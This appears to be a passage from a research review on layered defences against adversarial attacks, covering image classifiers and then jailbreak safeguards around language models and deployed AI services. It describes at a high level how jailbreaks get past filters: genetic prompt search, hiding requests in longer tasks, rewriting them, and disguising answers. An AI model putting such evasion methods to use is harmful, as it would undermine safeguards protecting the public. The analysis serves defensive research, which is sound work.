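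### All four combinations against self-tuning attacks

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested most directly whether a hardened model needs an active defence. They trained an ordinary and a hardened model of the same design on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which contains small pictures of handwritten digits. They attacked the models with HopSkipJump and BAGS, the random walk along the decision boundary. Each attack started from a picture with the chosen label, had up to 5,000 queries, and succeeded if it came within an $\ell_2$ distance of 3 of the original. Every test used the same 100 pairs of starting and original pictures.

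The active defence uses a neural network to turn each query into a list of numbers. If the list is within a certain distance of the list for the last query it flagged, the defence flags the new query and returns the model's second most likely label. It ignores which account sent a query. Half of the queries in the tests were harmless pictures with added noise, so the defence couldn't recognise an attack by noise alone.

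A reinforcement learning program tuned the attacks' settings separately for each model and defence. Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, BAGS succeeded on 5% of targets with its default settings and on all of them after tuning. When the active defence protected that model, tuning raised HopSkipJump's success rate from 7% to 85%, so the defence would have looked nearly sufficient in a test with default settings.

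The 5,000 queries exclude the attacker's practice. The paper's settings allow 5,000 to 100,000 practice queries per training run, and the researchers tried up to 30 combinations of settings and scoring rules for each scenario. The results therefore describe a well-prepared attacker.

The next table gives the attack success rates for a version of the active defence with a fixed, hand-chosen radius. The expected rate assumes that the two reductions multiply:

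$$a_{11}^{\text{expected}} = \frac{a_{10} \times a_{01}}{a_{00}}.$$

| Data and attack | Neither | Hardening only | Active defence only | Both | Both, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HopSkipJump | 74% | 34% | 61% | 25% | 28% |
| MNIST, BAGS | 78% | 51% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 100% | 100% | 85% | 86% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, BAGS | 100% | 100% | 93% | 81% | 93% |

Three of the four combined results are within three percentage points of the expected rate. But with only 100 targets, a measured rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 34%. The expected rate is uncertain too, because it depends on three measurements. For HopSkipJump on MNIST, if we treat the four measurements as independent, the true combined rate could be anywhere from 45% below the true expected rate to 44% above it. These data therefore can't rule out a sizeable interaction in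 either direction.

The combined rate for BAGS on CIFAR-10 is 12 points below the expected rate, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. One such gap among four comparisons is weak evidence of an interaction. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, since another run might produce a better or worse attacker. But comparing results on the same images across the four conditions could give more precise answers than the published totals.

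On the weak reading, each defence should add protection to the other. The table shows this clearly only for BAGS on CIFAR-10, where adding the active defence to the hardened model reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 81%, and adding hardening to the active defence reduced it from 93% to 81%. Two reductions on MNIST could easily be due to chance. Adding the active defence to the hardened model reduced HopSkipJump's success rate from 34% to 25%, and adding hardening to the active defence reduced that of BAGS from 29% to 22%. Hardening added no protection to the active defence against HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10.

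The combination looks better if the attacker can choose between the two attacks, as a real attacker could. On MNIST, the more successful attack in each case succeeds 78% of the time against the undefended model, 51% against hardening alone, 61% against the active defence alone and 25% against both. If the two reductions multiplied, the combined rate would be 40%. Hardening worked better against HopSkipJump and the active defence worked better against BAGS, so each helped against the attack that the other handled less well, even without transfer attacks.

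### A defence that also learns

The results changed considerably when the defence could learn its radius. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one, they trained the defence, froze it and then trained an attack against it. In the other, the attack and the defence learned at the same time. For this second test, the paper reports the best run for each side, and the table uses the attacker's. On CIFAR-10, the attacks could also disguise their queries with changes such as rotation and cropping.

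| Data and attack | Frozen defence: alone | Frozen: with hardening | Still learning: alone | Still learning: with hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HopSkipJump | 36% | 16% | 36% | 14% |
| MNIST, BAGS | 39% | 27% | 8% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 2% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, BAGS | 30% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

On MNIST, the combined rates again match multiplication closely. For HopSkipJump, multiplication predicts 17% with either version of the learned defence, and the measured rates were 16% and 14%. On CIFAR-10, hardening alone hadn't reduced the success rate, so multiplication predicts no benefit from adding it to the active defence. But adding hardening lowered the success rate of BAGS against the frozen defence from 30% to 9%, a difference too large to blame on chance. It also lowered the success rate of HopSkipJump against the defence that was still learning from 23% to 12%,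 but that drop is only about two standard errors.

Freezing a learned defence could leave it weaker than the hand-set version. On MNIST, BAGS succeeded on 39% of targets against the frozen defence and 29% against the fixed radius. The frozen defence had trained against a different attacker, which may explain this. Training both sides at once gave results too uneven for an operator to count on a good one. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, HopSkipJump's success rate was 23% in the attacker's best run and 1% in the defender's.

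The middle reading, that each defence is necessary and neither is sufficient, depends on the tolerated attack success rate $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 15%, the active defence keeps learning and the attacker chooses the better of the two attacks, then each defence fails alone on both datasets. The attack succeeds 51% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10 against hardening alone, and 36% and 23% against the active defence alone. The combination passes, at 14% and 12%. This is the best support for the middle reading in these experiments, but it is fragile. The combination fails on both datasets if $\tau$ is 10%, and with the frozen defence it fails on MNIST even at 15%. The 14% measured on MNIST is also compatible with a true rate above 20%.

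Even a clear pass would only show that these particular defences had to be combined to meet the standard. The hardened CIFAR-10 model was a small network trained for 20 epochs, half of them without adversarial examples. A much more effectively hardened model might meet the same standard without an active defence.

### How much the distance limit matters

The 100% success rates on hardened CIFAR-10 models make hardening look useless, but the threshold of 3 is largely responsible. The usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows an $\ell_2$ distance of at most

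$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

An attack could therefore succeed with a change 1.7 times as long as any that adversarial training normally covers. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe their training method but don't give the radius. If they used the usual radius, many of the successful changes may have been outside the range the model had learned to withstand.

With no active defence, however, the attacks ended at greater distances on the hardened model. The tuned HopSkipJump reached a mean distance of 0.39 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 0.73 on the hardened one, and BAGS reached 0.49 and 0.79. RobustBench's $\ell_2$ ranking for CIFAR-10 allows a distance of 0.5, which lies between the two means for each attack, though only just above the ordinary model's mean for BAGS. The means don't show how many attacks ended below 0.5, but success rates at that limit would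 probably have shown a clear benefit from hardening.

Other experiments suggest that hardening can make label-only searches much less effective. Sitawarin and colleagues gave HopSkipJump 1,000 queries and measured the average $\ell_\infty$ change it made to CIFAR-10 images. The average was 0.028 on an ordinary model, just within the usual limit of 0.031, and 0.154 on an adversarially trained one. But on ImageNet, adversarial training made almost no difference, with averages of 0.200 and 0.197.

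*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) reports success rates for label-only attacks on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. With 1,000 queries, the paper's own attack succeeded on 22.5% of targets against one model and 31.9% against the other, and the paper reports that hardening reduced attack success by about 70%. These attacks used a substitute model. But the hardened models labelled only 67% and 68% of unaltered pictures correctly, so their operators would have given up a lot of accuracy for that protection.

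The limit has a different effect on MNIST, where researchers usually allow changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. A digit has 784 pixels, so a change within that limit can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 8.4. The threshold of 3 is therefore well within the range of distances that hardening usually covers. This may be why hardening reduced HopSkipJump's success rate from 74% to 34% on MNIST but had no visible effect on CIFAR-10.

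It may also explain why hardening seemed to help on CIFAR-10 only when an active defence was present. On a bare model, both attacks got so close to the original image that a somewhat larger final distance didn't change the success rate. With an active defence, many attacks ended near the threshold, where the same proportional increase could turn a success into a failure. Against BAGS, hardening multiplied the mean distance by about 1.6 on the bare model, 1.5 behind the frozen defence and 1.2 behind the fixed one, so the active defence didn't make hardening more effective by this measure.

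The HopSkipJump distances support the strong reading even less. On CIFAR-10, hardening nearly doubled the attack's final distance from the original image without an active defence, but slightly reduced it, from 2.12 to 1.94, with the fixed active defence in place. A few failed attacks that ended far from the original could distort these averages. Medians, or success rates at several distance thresholds, would be better evidence.

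### When adding a defence helped the attacker

Hardening sometimes made a protected service easier to attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested Blacklight against the method of Feng and colleagues, which learns how the detector measures similarity. With HopSkipJump as the underlying attack, the method succeeded on 50% of targets when Blacklight protected the ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 72% when it protected the hardened one, a difference of more than three standard errors. The attack also ended closer to the original pictures on the hardened model, at an average distance of 3.26 compared with 4.67 on the ordinary one, so the threshold can't explain this result.

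Hardening also raised the attack's success rate against the learned active defence, from 50% to 65%, when the defence's training hadn't included this attack. After the defence was retrained against the attack, the rates fell to 5% on the ordinary model and 7% on the hardened one. On MNIST, however, hardening reduced the attack's success rate against Blacklight from 46% to 17%.

The CIFAR-10 result refutes the weak reading as a general rule, since adding hardening to an active defence raised the success rate of one attack. The reason is unclear. One guess is that a hardened model has a smoother boundary, so the widely spaced queries this attack uses to avoid detection remain more informative. Unlike in the original work by Feng and colleagues, the service never openly refused a query, so the attack had to treat any label other than its target as a refusal.

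These results don't show that an operator who uses Blacklight should avoid hardening. A sensible attacker would use the most effective attack available, and the self-tuning BAGS already succeeded on 98% of targets when Blacklight protected the ordinary CIFAR-10 model. The comparable results for the hardened model would show whether the overall risk rose or fell, but the paper lists identical figures for BAGS and HopSkipJump there, probably because of a copying error.

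The MNIST results for the self-tuning attacks against Blacklight don't have this problem. HopSkipJump succeeded on 52% of targets with Blacklight alone and 19% with Blacklight and hardening together, compared with the 24% expected if the two defences' effects multiply. For BAGS the rates were 17% and 13%, with 11% expected. Both differences from the expected rates are well within the range of chance.

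An active defence can also help a badly tuned attack. With default settings, BAGS succeeded on 3% of targets against the bare MNIST model but 22% when the fixed active defence protected it. Adding the same defence to the hardened model raised the rate from 2% to 17%. These success rates go against the claim in Proposition III.2 that an attack which doesn't adapt performs worse against an active defence. However, the proposition concerns mean distance, which did increase slightly.

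One possible explanation is that false answers lengthen the moves BAGS makes towards the original. If the default moves were too cautious, the defence may have accidentally corrected them on some targets. A competent attacker would gain nothing from this, because tuning the attack on the bare model raised the attack's success rate to 78%.

### What harmless users pay

Hardening reduced accuracy on the harmless CIFAR-10 pictures by 3.9 points, from 91.7% to 87.8%, but by only 0.2 points on MNIST. The active defence reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.4 points while half of the traffic came from an attacker. But few services are under attack half of the time, so its effect on accuracy when there is no attack matters more.

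Tsingenopoulos and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 without retraining the defences, which had been trained on a high share of attack queries. Adding an active defence lowered a model's accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points. In the worst case, hardening and the active defence together reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 86.7%. For a service with a million harmless queries a day, that would mean about 50,000 more wrong answers daily, roughly 39,000 from hardening and 11,000 from the active defence.

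Misdirection could affect more harmless queries in real traffic than it did in these tests. The harmless queries here were separate pictures, whereas the camera sequences that Lee and colleagues used caused many false alarms in Blacklight. A defence that flags queries near the last suspicious one might make similar mistakes. Retraining the defence for traffic with a lower share of attacks could reduce these mistakes but might also let more attacks through.

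Other combinations may lose less accuracy. PubDef's training reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by only 0.2 points, compared with 6.8 points for the ensemble adversarial training that Chen and colleagues used. Neither study tested PubDef with the learned active defence. If the two defences' losses simply added up, the pair would lose about 1.4 points and protect against both transfer attacks and searches. But PubDef offers little resistance to searches by itself, so the active defence would have to withstand self-tuning attackers almost alone.

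## Measurements of layered safeguards around language models

In the image experiments, the reductions in attack success from hardening and an active defence often nearly multiplied. Developers of language models hope for a similar effect when they stack several safeguards around a chatbot or agent. Several studies from 2026 measured whether the safeguards miss different attacks, or tested whole stacks.

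### What shared misses cost

Suppose one layer misses a share $p_1$ of attacks and another misses a share $p_2$. The joint miss rate, the share that both miss, is

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. If the layers fail independently, $r$ is zero and only the product $p_1p_2$ remains. If they tend to miss the same attacks, $r$ is positive and the joint miss rate is higher.

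For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, a correlation of $r = 0.43$ between their misses raises the joint miss rate from 1% to $0.01 + 0.43 \times 0.09$, or about 4.9%. The second layer then stops only about half of the attacks that get past the first, instead of 90%. An operator who multiplied the two miss rates would underestimate the joint miss rate almost fivefold.

Two layers can fail to complement each other even when the correlation between their misses, $r$, is low. If a strong layer misses 3% of attacks and a weak one misses 72%, $r$ can't exceed about 0.11, even when the weak layer misses everything that the strong one misses and therefore adds nothing.

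Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, made the general argument that shared failures can undermine a stack of safeguards. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. They then assessed seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make such methods fail. Three of the easiest methods to adopt are training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. They judged all three to be vulnerable to the same five conditions, largely because the methods rely on the same training process.

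Dung and Mai's assessment is a matter of judgement, which they call exploratory, and it concerns alignment methods, not defences against black-box attackers. But their advice to favour techniques with different weaknesses, even if they are less reliable, follows from the formula. If one layer misses 10% of attacks, adding another 10% layer with a correlation of 0.43 leaves 4.9% of attacks missed by both, while adding an independent layer that misses 20% leaves 2%.

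### Judges and rules

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured these correlations for safeguards around AI agents, which can run commands and change files as well as write text. The safeguards check each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. Yang used 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The others were language models acting as judges.

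| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The result for the two judges corresponds to a correlation of 0.43, which was also the median across all pairs of judges when Yang counted referrals to a human as misses. To make such results easier to compare, Yang converts them into an equivalent number of independent layers,

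$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g},$$

where $P$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. The two judges in the table are worth about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with a judge about 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was worth 1.26 layers when referrals counted as misses.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. When referrals counted as misses, extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Yang also compared adding the original rules to a group of three judges with adding a fourth judge. Across the four possible groups, the rules caught a total of 86 actions that the group had missed, and a fourth judge caught 22. These totals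 fell to 31 and 21 when referrals counted as catches, so much of the rules' advantage depends on whether a person reviews the referred actions.

The choice of examples favoured the rules somewhat. Their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections and added rules after finding gaps in another. On the third, which the developers had held back, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. On a collection from another research team, every layer missed most of the dangerous actions, and the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

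Yang also does not claim that rules and judges are independent. Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge in the table, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%.

More importantly, nobody was trying to get past these safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can rewrite an action until none of them matches. The rules and the judge together then protect no better than the judge alone, which misses 10.5% of dangerous actions even if the rewriting doesn't confuse it. Yang therefore limits the results to these collections and doesn't present them as describing the worst case.

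Layers can also draw on different evidence when one of them is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found on a fixed set of jailbreaks that a probe and a separately trained classifier can resist jailbreaks better together than either does alone, and that the two seem to detect complementary signals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a system that uses the probe's score when it is extreme and sends the remaining 8% of cases to a language model. This system made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

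### When the attacker adapts to each layer

An attacker who adapts can change both how often each safeguard misses an attack and how much those misses overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested this with seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small open model with little safety training. Two examine the wording of the prompt, two are probes, and one is a guard model. Another adds an instruction encouraging the model to refuse harmful requests. The last sends altered copies of the prompt to the model and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse.

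The attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. For each request, a genetic search combined and altered stock sentences around the request and kept the most promising versions, testing a median of 720 candidates. The search took the safeguard into account and used the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. This is more information than a black-box attacker normally gets from a chatbot, so the results are for a stronger attacker than usual.

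The genetic search succeeded on 74% of requests when there was no safeguard. Adding the guard model cut this to 3%, but adding any one of the other six safeguards left it between 65% and 75%. Some of those six had looked effective in easier tests. A filter that flags text to which the language model assigns low probability blocked every prompt that ended in a fixed string of odd characters designed to defeat safety training, but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. The better probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the optimised ones. The benefit that Cunningham and colleagues found on fixed jailbreaks may therefore shrink against an attacker who can optimise prompts against the probe.

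Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things that people can mean when they say that safeguards fail together.

| Meaning | Test | Result on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| The same harmful requests get past both | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which requests succeed | Correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 between safeguards other than the guard model |
| Both miss the same prompt | Send the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard | Four of the seven almost never changed the model's answer |
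| An attack gets past the whole stack | Attack the assembled safeguards | 57% success with six safeguards, without the guard model |

The correlations in the top row show that the safeguards' misses overlapped, but no more than we would expect from attacking the same model twice with the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the attack on the bare model, without safeguards, and compared which requests succeeded in each run. The average correlation between two runs was 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by more than 0.026, and the baseline itself varied by 0.094 between pairs of runs.

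The overlap arises partly because the model complies with some harmful requests more readily than others. After adjusting for this, the average correlation between safeguards other than the guard model fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The overlap matters to an operator whatever its cause, since the easy requests still get past several layers. But if the weakness lies mostly in the model, replacing one filter with a different kind may achieve less than training the model to refuse those requests.

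The joint miss formula applies directly only to the test with shared prompts. In that test, neither the filter for improbable text nor the weaker probe blocked any of the 800 prompts, so the model gave the same answers with either safeguard as with none. This produced a correlation of 1 between the two safeguards, which does not prove that they share a weakness. The guard model blocked 786 of the prompts.

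The low correlations between the guard model and the other safeguards understate how much their misses overlap. When each safeguard faced its own attack, the correlation between the guard model and the improbable-text filter was 0.11, which is about the highest possible when the guard model misses 3% of requests and the filter misses 72%. Nearly every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter, so the low correlation is not evidence that the filter would catch what the guard model misses.

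### Attacking the assembled stack

Without the guard model, the six remaining safeguards together let 57% of attacks through, while the best of them alone let 65% through. When the six were attacked separately, only 47% of requests got past every one of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that testing safeguards separately makes a stack look safer than it is, and they attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards.

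Chance in the search could explain much of the gap without any interaction. Two runs against the bare model, each with 74% success and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests:

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67.$$

Comparing the two runs would suggest that a safeguard was at work when there was none. The four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested show a gap of about this size. Separate attacks on the two members of a pair both succeeded on 59% to 67% of requests, while attacks on the assembled pairs succeeded on 66% to 76%. None of these pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Whatever the reason for the gap, an operator can't work out the attack success rate against a stack by counting the requests on which every layer failed when attacked separately.

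The extra layers caused many more refusals of harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The bare model refused 8% of them, and the model with the guard refused 26%. All seven safeguards together refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused by itself. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, the full stack refused all but two. The full stack lowered the attack's success rate to 2.3%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

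The guard model's effectiveness also depended on the attack. In a further test, an attacking language model read the target's replies and rewrote the request itself. This attack tried a median of only 24 candidates per request and succeeded on just 22% of requests against the bare model. With the guard model present, it still succeeded on 19%, compared with 3% for the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the guard recognised the stock sentences in the genetic search's prompts as signs of a jailbreak, while the rewritten requests looked harmless.

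An attacker who could try both methods would have succeeded on 21% of requests, but an operator who tested only the genetic search would have concluded that the guard model was nearly sufficient. The other safeguards might have helped more against the rewritten requests, but the study tested combinations of safeguards only against the genetic search.

### Stacks against a wider range of attacks

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, obtained much better results from stacked defences. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences and limited the attacker to single prompts, with no access to the model's internals. Some of the attacks were transfer attacks. The defences were guards that check the prompt, methods that modify the prompt, and guards that check the answer.

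Testing every combination would have taken too many resources, so Luo and Han first ran the attacks on six undefended models and chose five representative attacks. They then discarded the defences that most reduced the quality of ordinary answers, and tested combinations of the rest on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They counted an attack as successful on a request if any attempt worked within a budget of 5 to 80 queries, depending on the type of attack.

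The strongest recommended combination has two guards on the prompt, a reminder to behave responsibly added to the prompt, and three guards on the answer. It reduced attack success by 97.4% on average. On three other models, it lowered scores in a test of ordinary answers by an average of 9.2% in relative terms. The guards have 43 billion parameters in total, several times as many as some of the models they protect, and the combination added about two seconds to each response. A much lighter pair of prompt guards reduced attack success by 86.7% with no extra delay and a similar loss of quality.

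Success rates differ greatly between attacks, which the average does not show. The table gives the rates for the two attacks that most often got past the stack, with Vicuna first and GPT-3.5 second. SequentialBreak hides the harmful request within a longer task, and ReNeLLM uses a language model to rewrite and disguise it.

| Defence | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 100% | 91% / 95% |
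| Prompt guards | 19% / 21% | 48% / 50% |
| Reminder | 96% / 98% | 92% / 94% |
| Answer guards | 53% / 51% | 4% / 2% |
| Prompt and answer guards | 19% / 15% | 1% / 1% |
| All three | 5% / 6% | 5% / 7% |

The prompt guards worked better against SequentialBreak, and the answer guards worked better against ReNeLLM. An attacker who could choose between these two attacks would succeed about half the time against either set of guards alone, but only 15% to 19% of the time against both sets together. Layers can thus complement each other across attacks even if they overlap on a particular one. On Vicuna, for example, the answer guards alone halved SequentialBreak's success rate but did not lower it further when added to the prompt guards.

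The reminder looks almost useless alone. It lowered SequentialBreak's success rate on Vicuna only from 100% to 96%, but between the prompt guards and the answer guards it lowered the rate from 19% to 5%. The number of attempts probably explains the difference. A single round of SequentialBreak, which tries three versions of the prompt, succeeded on 52% of requests without the reminder and 31% with it, but after twelve rounds nearly every request had succeeded either way. The guards stop most attempts, so lowering the chance of success per attempt has more effect on the final result.

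However, adding the reminder to both sets of guards seems to have helped the ReNeLLM attack. Its successes rose from 2 to 12 out of 200 across the two models, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Luo and Han warn that a modified prompt may change how an answer guard behaves, which could explain the increase. A defence can therefore interfere with others even when it acts at a different stage, as Duddu and colleagues found for other combinations.

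The 97.4% reduction probably overstates the protection against a determined attacker. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on undefended models, which could leave out attacks that can get past particular guards. The prompts also weren't optimised against the stack, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how much changing the attack can matter. However, the stack remained effective on newer models and mostly different harmful requests, reducing attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also refused about 8% of harmless prompts chosen to resemble dangerous ones, none of which either model refused without the stack.

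### What the results mean for hardening

Almost all the layers in these studies are stateless filters, so the studies provide better evidence about layering in general than about combining hardening with stateful detection. They don't measure how much the attacks that get past a safety-trained model overlap with the attacks a stateful detector misses.

The overlap may be smaller in that case, because a stateful detector uses evidence that no single prompt contains. Stateless filters lack this advantage, and Tramèr's theorem suggests that robust ones are about as hard to build as hardened models. If Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search had run through a public service, it would have given a stateful detector plenty to examine. The rewriting attack would have given the detector much less, because it tried only 24 candidates per request. Both hardening and monitoring may also miss the split-up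 tasks that Sun and colleagues studied.

Luo and Han left out defences that train the model, because most operators can't retrain the models they use. Alotaibi and Ahmed provide partial evidence on hardening by repeating their genetic search on Llama 2, which is the same size as Vicuna but refuses harmful requests far more readily.

| | Vicuna, weak safety training | Llama 2, strong safety training |
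|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no safeguards | 74% | 14.7% |
| Attack success, six safeguards without the guard model | 57.3% | 6.3% |
| Attack success, guard model alone | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Attack success, all seven safeguards | 2.3% | 0% |
| Harmless counterparts refused, no safeguards | 8% | 50% |
| Harmless counterparts refused, all seven safeguards | 83% | 100% |

The safeguards and the stronger training each lowered attack success when added to the other, as the weak reading predicts. The strong reading, that each defence makes the other more valuable, fits the relative reductions in attack success but not the absolute ones. The six safeguards without the guard model reduced success by 57% on Llama 2 and 23% on Vicuna, or by 8 and 17 percentage points respectively. The instruction that encourages refusals lowered success on Llama 2 to 5.3% by itself, so the gain there didn't require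 the stack.

The comparison between Vicuna and Llama 2 isn't fair because it doesn't hold the false positive rate fixed. Llama 2 refused half of the harmless counterparts before Alotaibi and Ahmed added any safeguards, and all of them with all seven safeguards in place. None of the 300 attack attempts against that stack succeeded, but the service would have been useless for harmless requests of this kind. The two models may also differ in ways other than their safety training.

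The 14.7% figure for Llama 2 probably also understates its weakness. The genetic search found better prompts when it attacked Llama 2 through the safeguard that compares answers to altered prompts than when it attacked the bare model. In one run, those prompts succeeded on 42% of requests when Alotaibi and Ahmed sent them to Llama 2 without any safeguard. Part of the apparent benefit of strong safety training therefore came from the search of the bare model missing its weak points.

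Luo and Han's initial tests, which included the same two models, support the same conclusion. When they sent plain harmful requests up to 36 times each, Vicuna eventually answered 94% of them and Llama 2 only 9%. With SequentialBreak and the same number of attempts, the success rates were 100% and 97%. Llama 2's training gave it almost no protection against this attack, so an operator relying on that training would have needed another defence. It is less clear that an operator with strong active defences also needs a hardened model. Luo and Han's strongest stack held every attack they tested it against to a success rate of 5% or less on Vicuna, despite the model's weak safety training. An operator willing to tolerate 10% would not have needed further hardening, at least against attackers who don't adapt to the stack.

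## Evidence from deployed AI services

The safeguards in those laboratory tests blocked prompts and answers but took no action against the people sending the prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI combine safety training and classifiers with enforcement against users' accounts. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its classifiers, but much less is public about how well account enforcement works.

### How the layers divide the work

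Safety training should make the model itself refuse harmful requests, even those that use a jailbreak. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Classifiers should catch the jailbreaks that persuade the model to answer, but they cover only subjects in which misuse could do serious harm. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. A flagged request is not always refused. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a very broad range of biology questions sent the user to an older model, Opus 4.8.

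Account enforcement deals with misuse that shows up only over time. OpenAI looks for such misuse after conversations have ended and acts against the people responsible. For accounts it considers higher risk, the model also refuses a broader range of cyber requests and the monitoring uses more context. If OpenAI's risk assessment draws on earlier conversations, as seems likely, these adjustments are a stateful active defence that is subtler than a ban.

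Both companies also limit who can use the riskiest abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes two versions with identical weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has strict safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in fields such as biology, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Vetting gives the service some of the links between requests and users that traffic alone doesn't provide.

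The layers don't all improve together. In the same document, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations on its own website improved the results. Anthropic also accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless uses, because it wanted a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber skills.

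### The public test of Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed the best-documented of these layers at Anthropic and describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a constitution, a list of rules that sets out permitted and forbidden content, and had a language model generate examples from it to train two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the protected model writes it and can stop it partway.

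Anthropic tried 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks on a Claude model with and without classifiers. With safety training alone, 86% succeeded, and adding the classifiers cut this to 4.4%. The classifiers raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase that could have been due to chance. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

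The jailbreaks in that comparison didn't adapt to the classifiers' responses, so Anthropic also paid people to attack the system and look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly all questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that these matter most because a non-expert who wanted to make a weapon would need many detailed and reliable answers. In the first programme, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on an early prototype without finding one. One apparent success came from a programming error that let participants see up to 128 further tokens, or pieces of text, after the classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype refused harmless questions too often for normal use.

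A public test of an improved version ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. All 339 got past the first question, though the count may leave out people who never did. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants then succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another of the four borderline because the participant had to supply parts of an answer and change the method for some questions.

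The number of successes among those 339 people therefore ranges from one, if the attacker needs a reliable method, to 339, if a single answer is enough. An operator can't compare these results with another study's attack success rate without first checking what counted as success.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged and didn't investigate people who kept setting them off. Participants averaged almost 900 chats each, which would have provided ample evidence for action against their accounts. Such action might have stopped many of them early, or they might have carried on from new accounts.

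### A cheaper successor

Attackers had beaten the first classifiers by scattering a request through a longer text, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. They noted that such tricks also make the model less useful. On a test of difficult science questions, one trick cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

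Checking everything twice with a large classifier takes a lot of compute, so the final system checks all traffic with a probe, which takes almost none, and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The table shows what paid attackers found in each version. A high-risk jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

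| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

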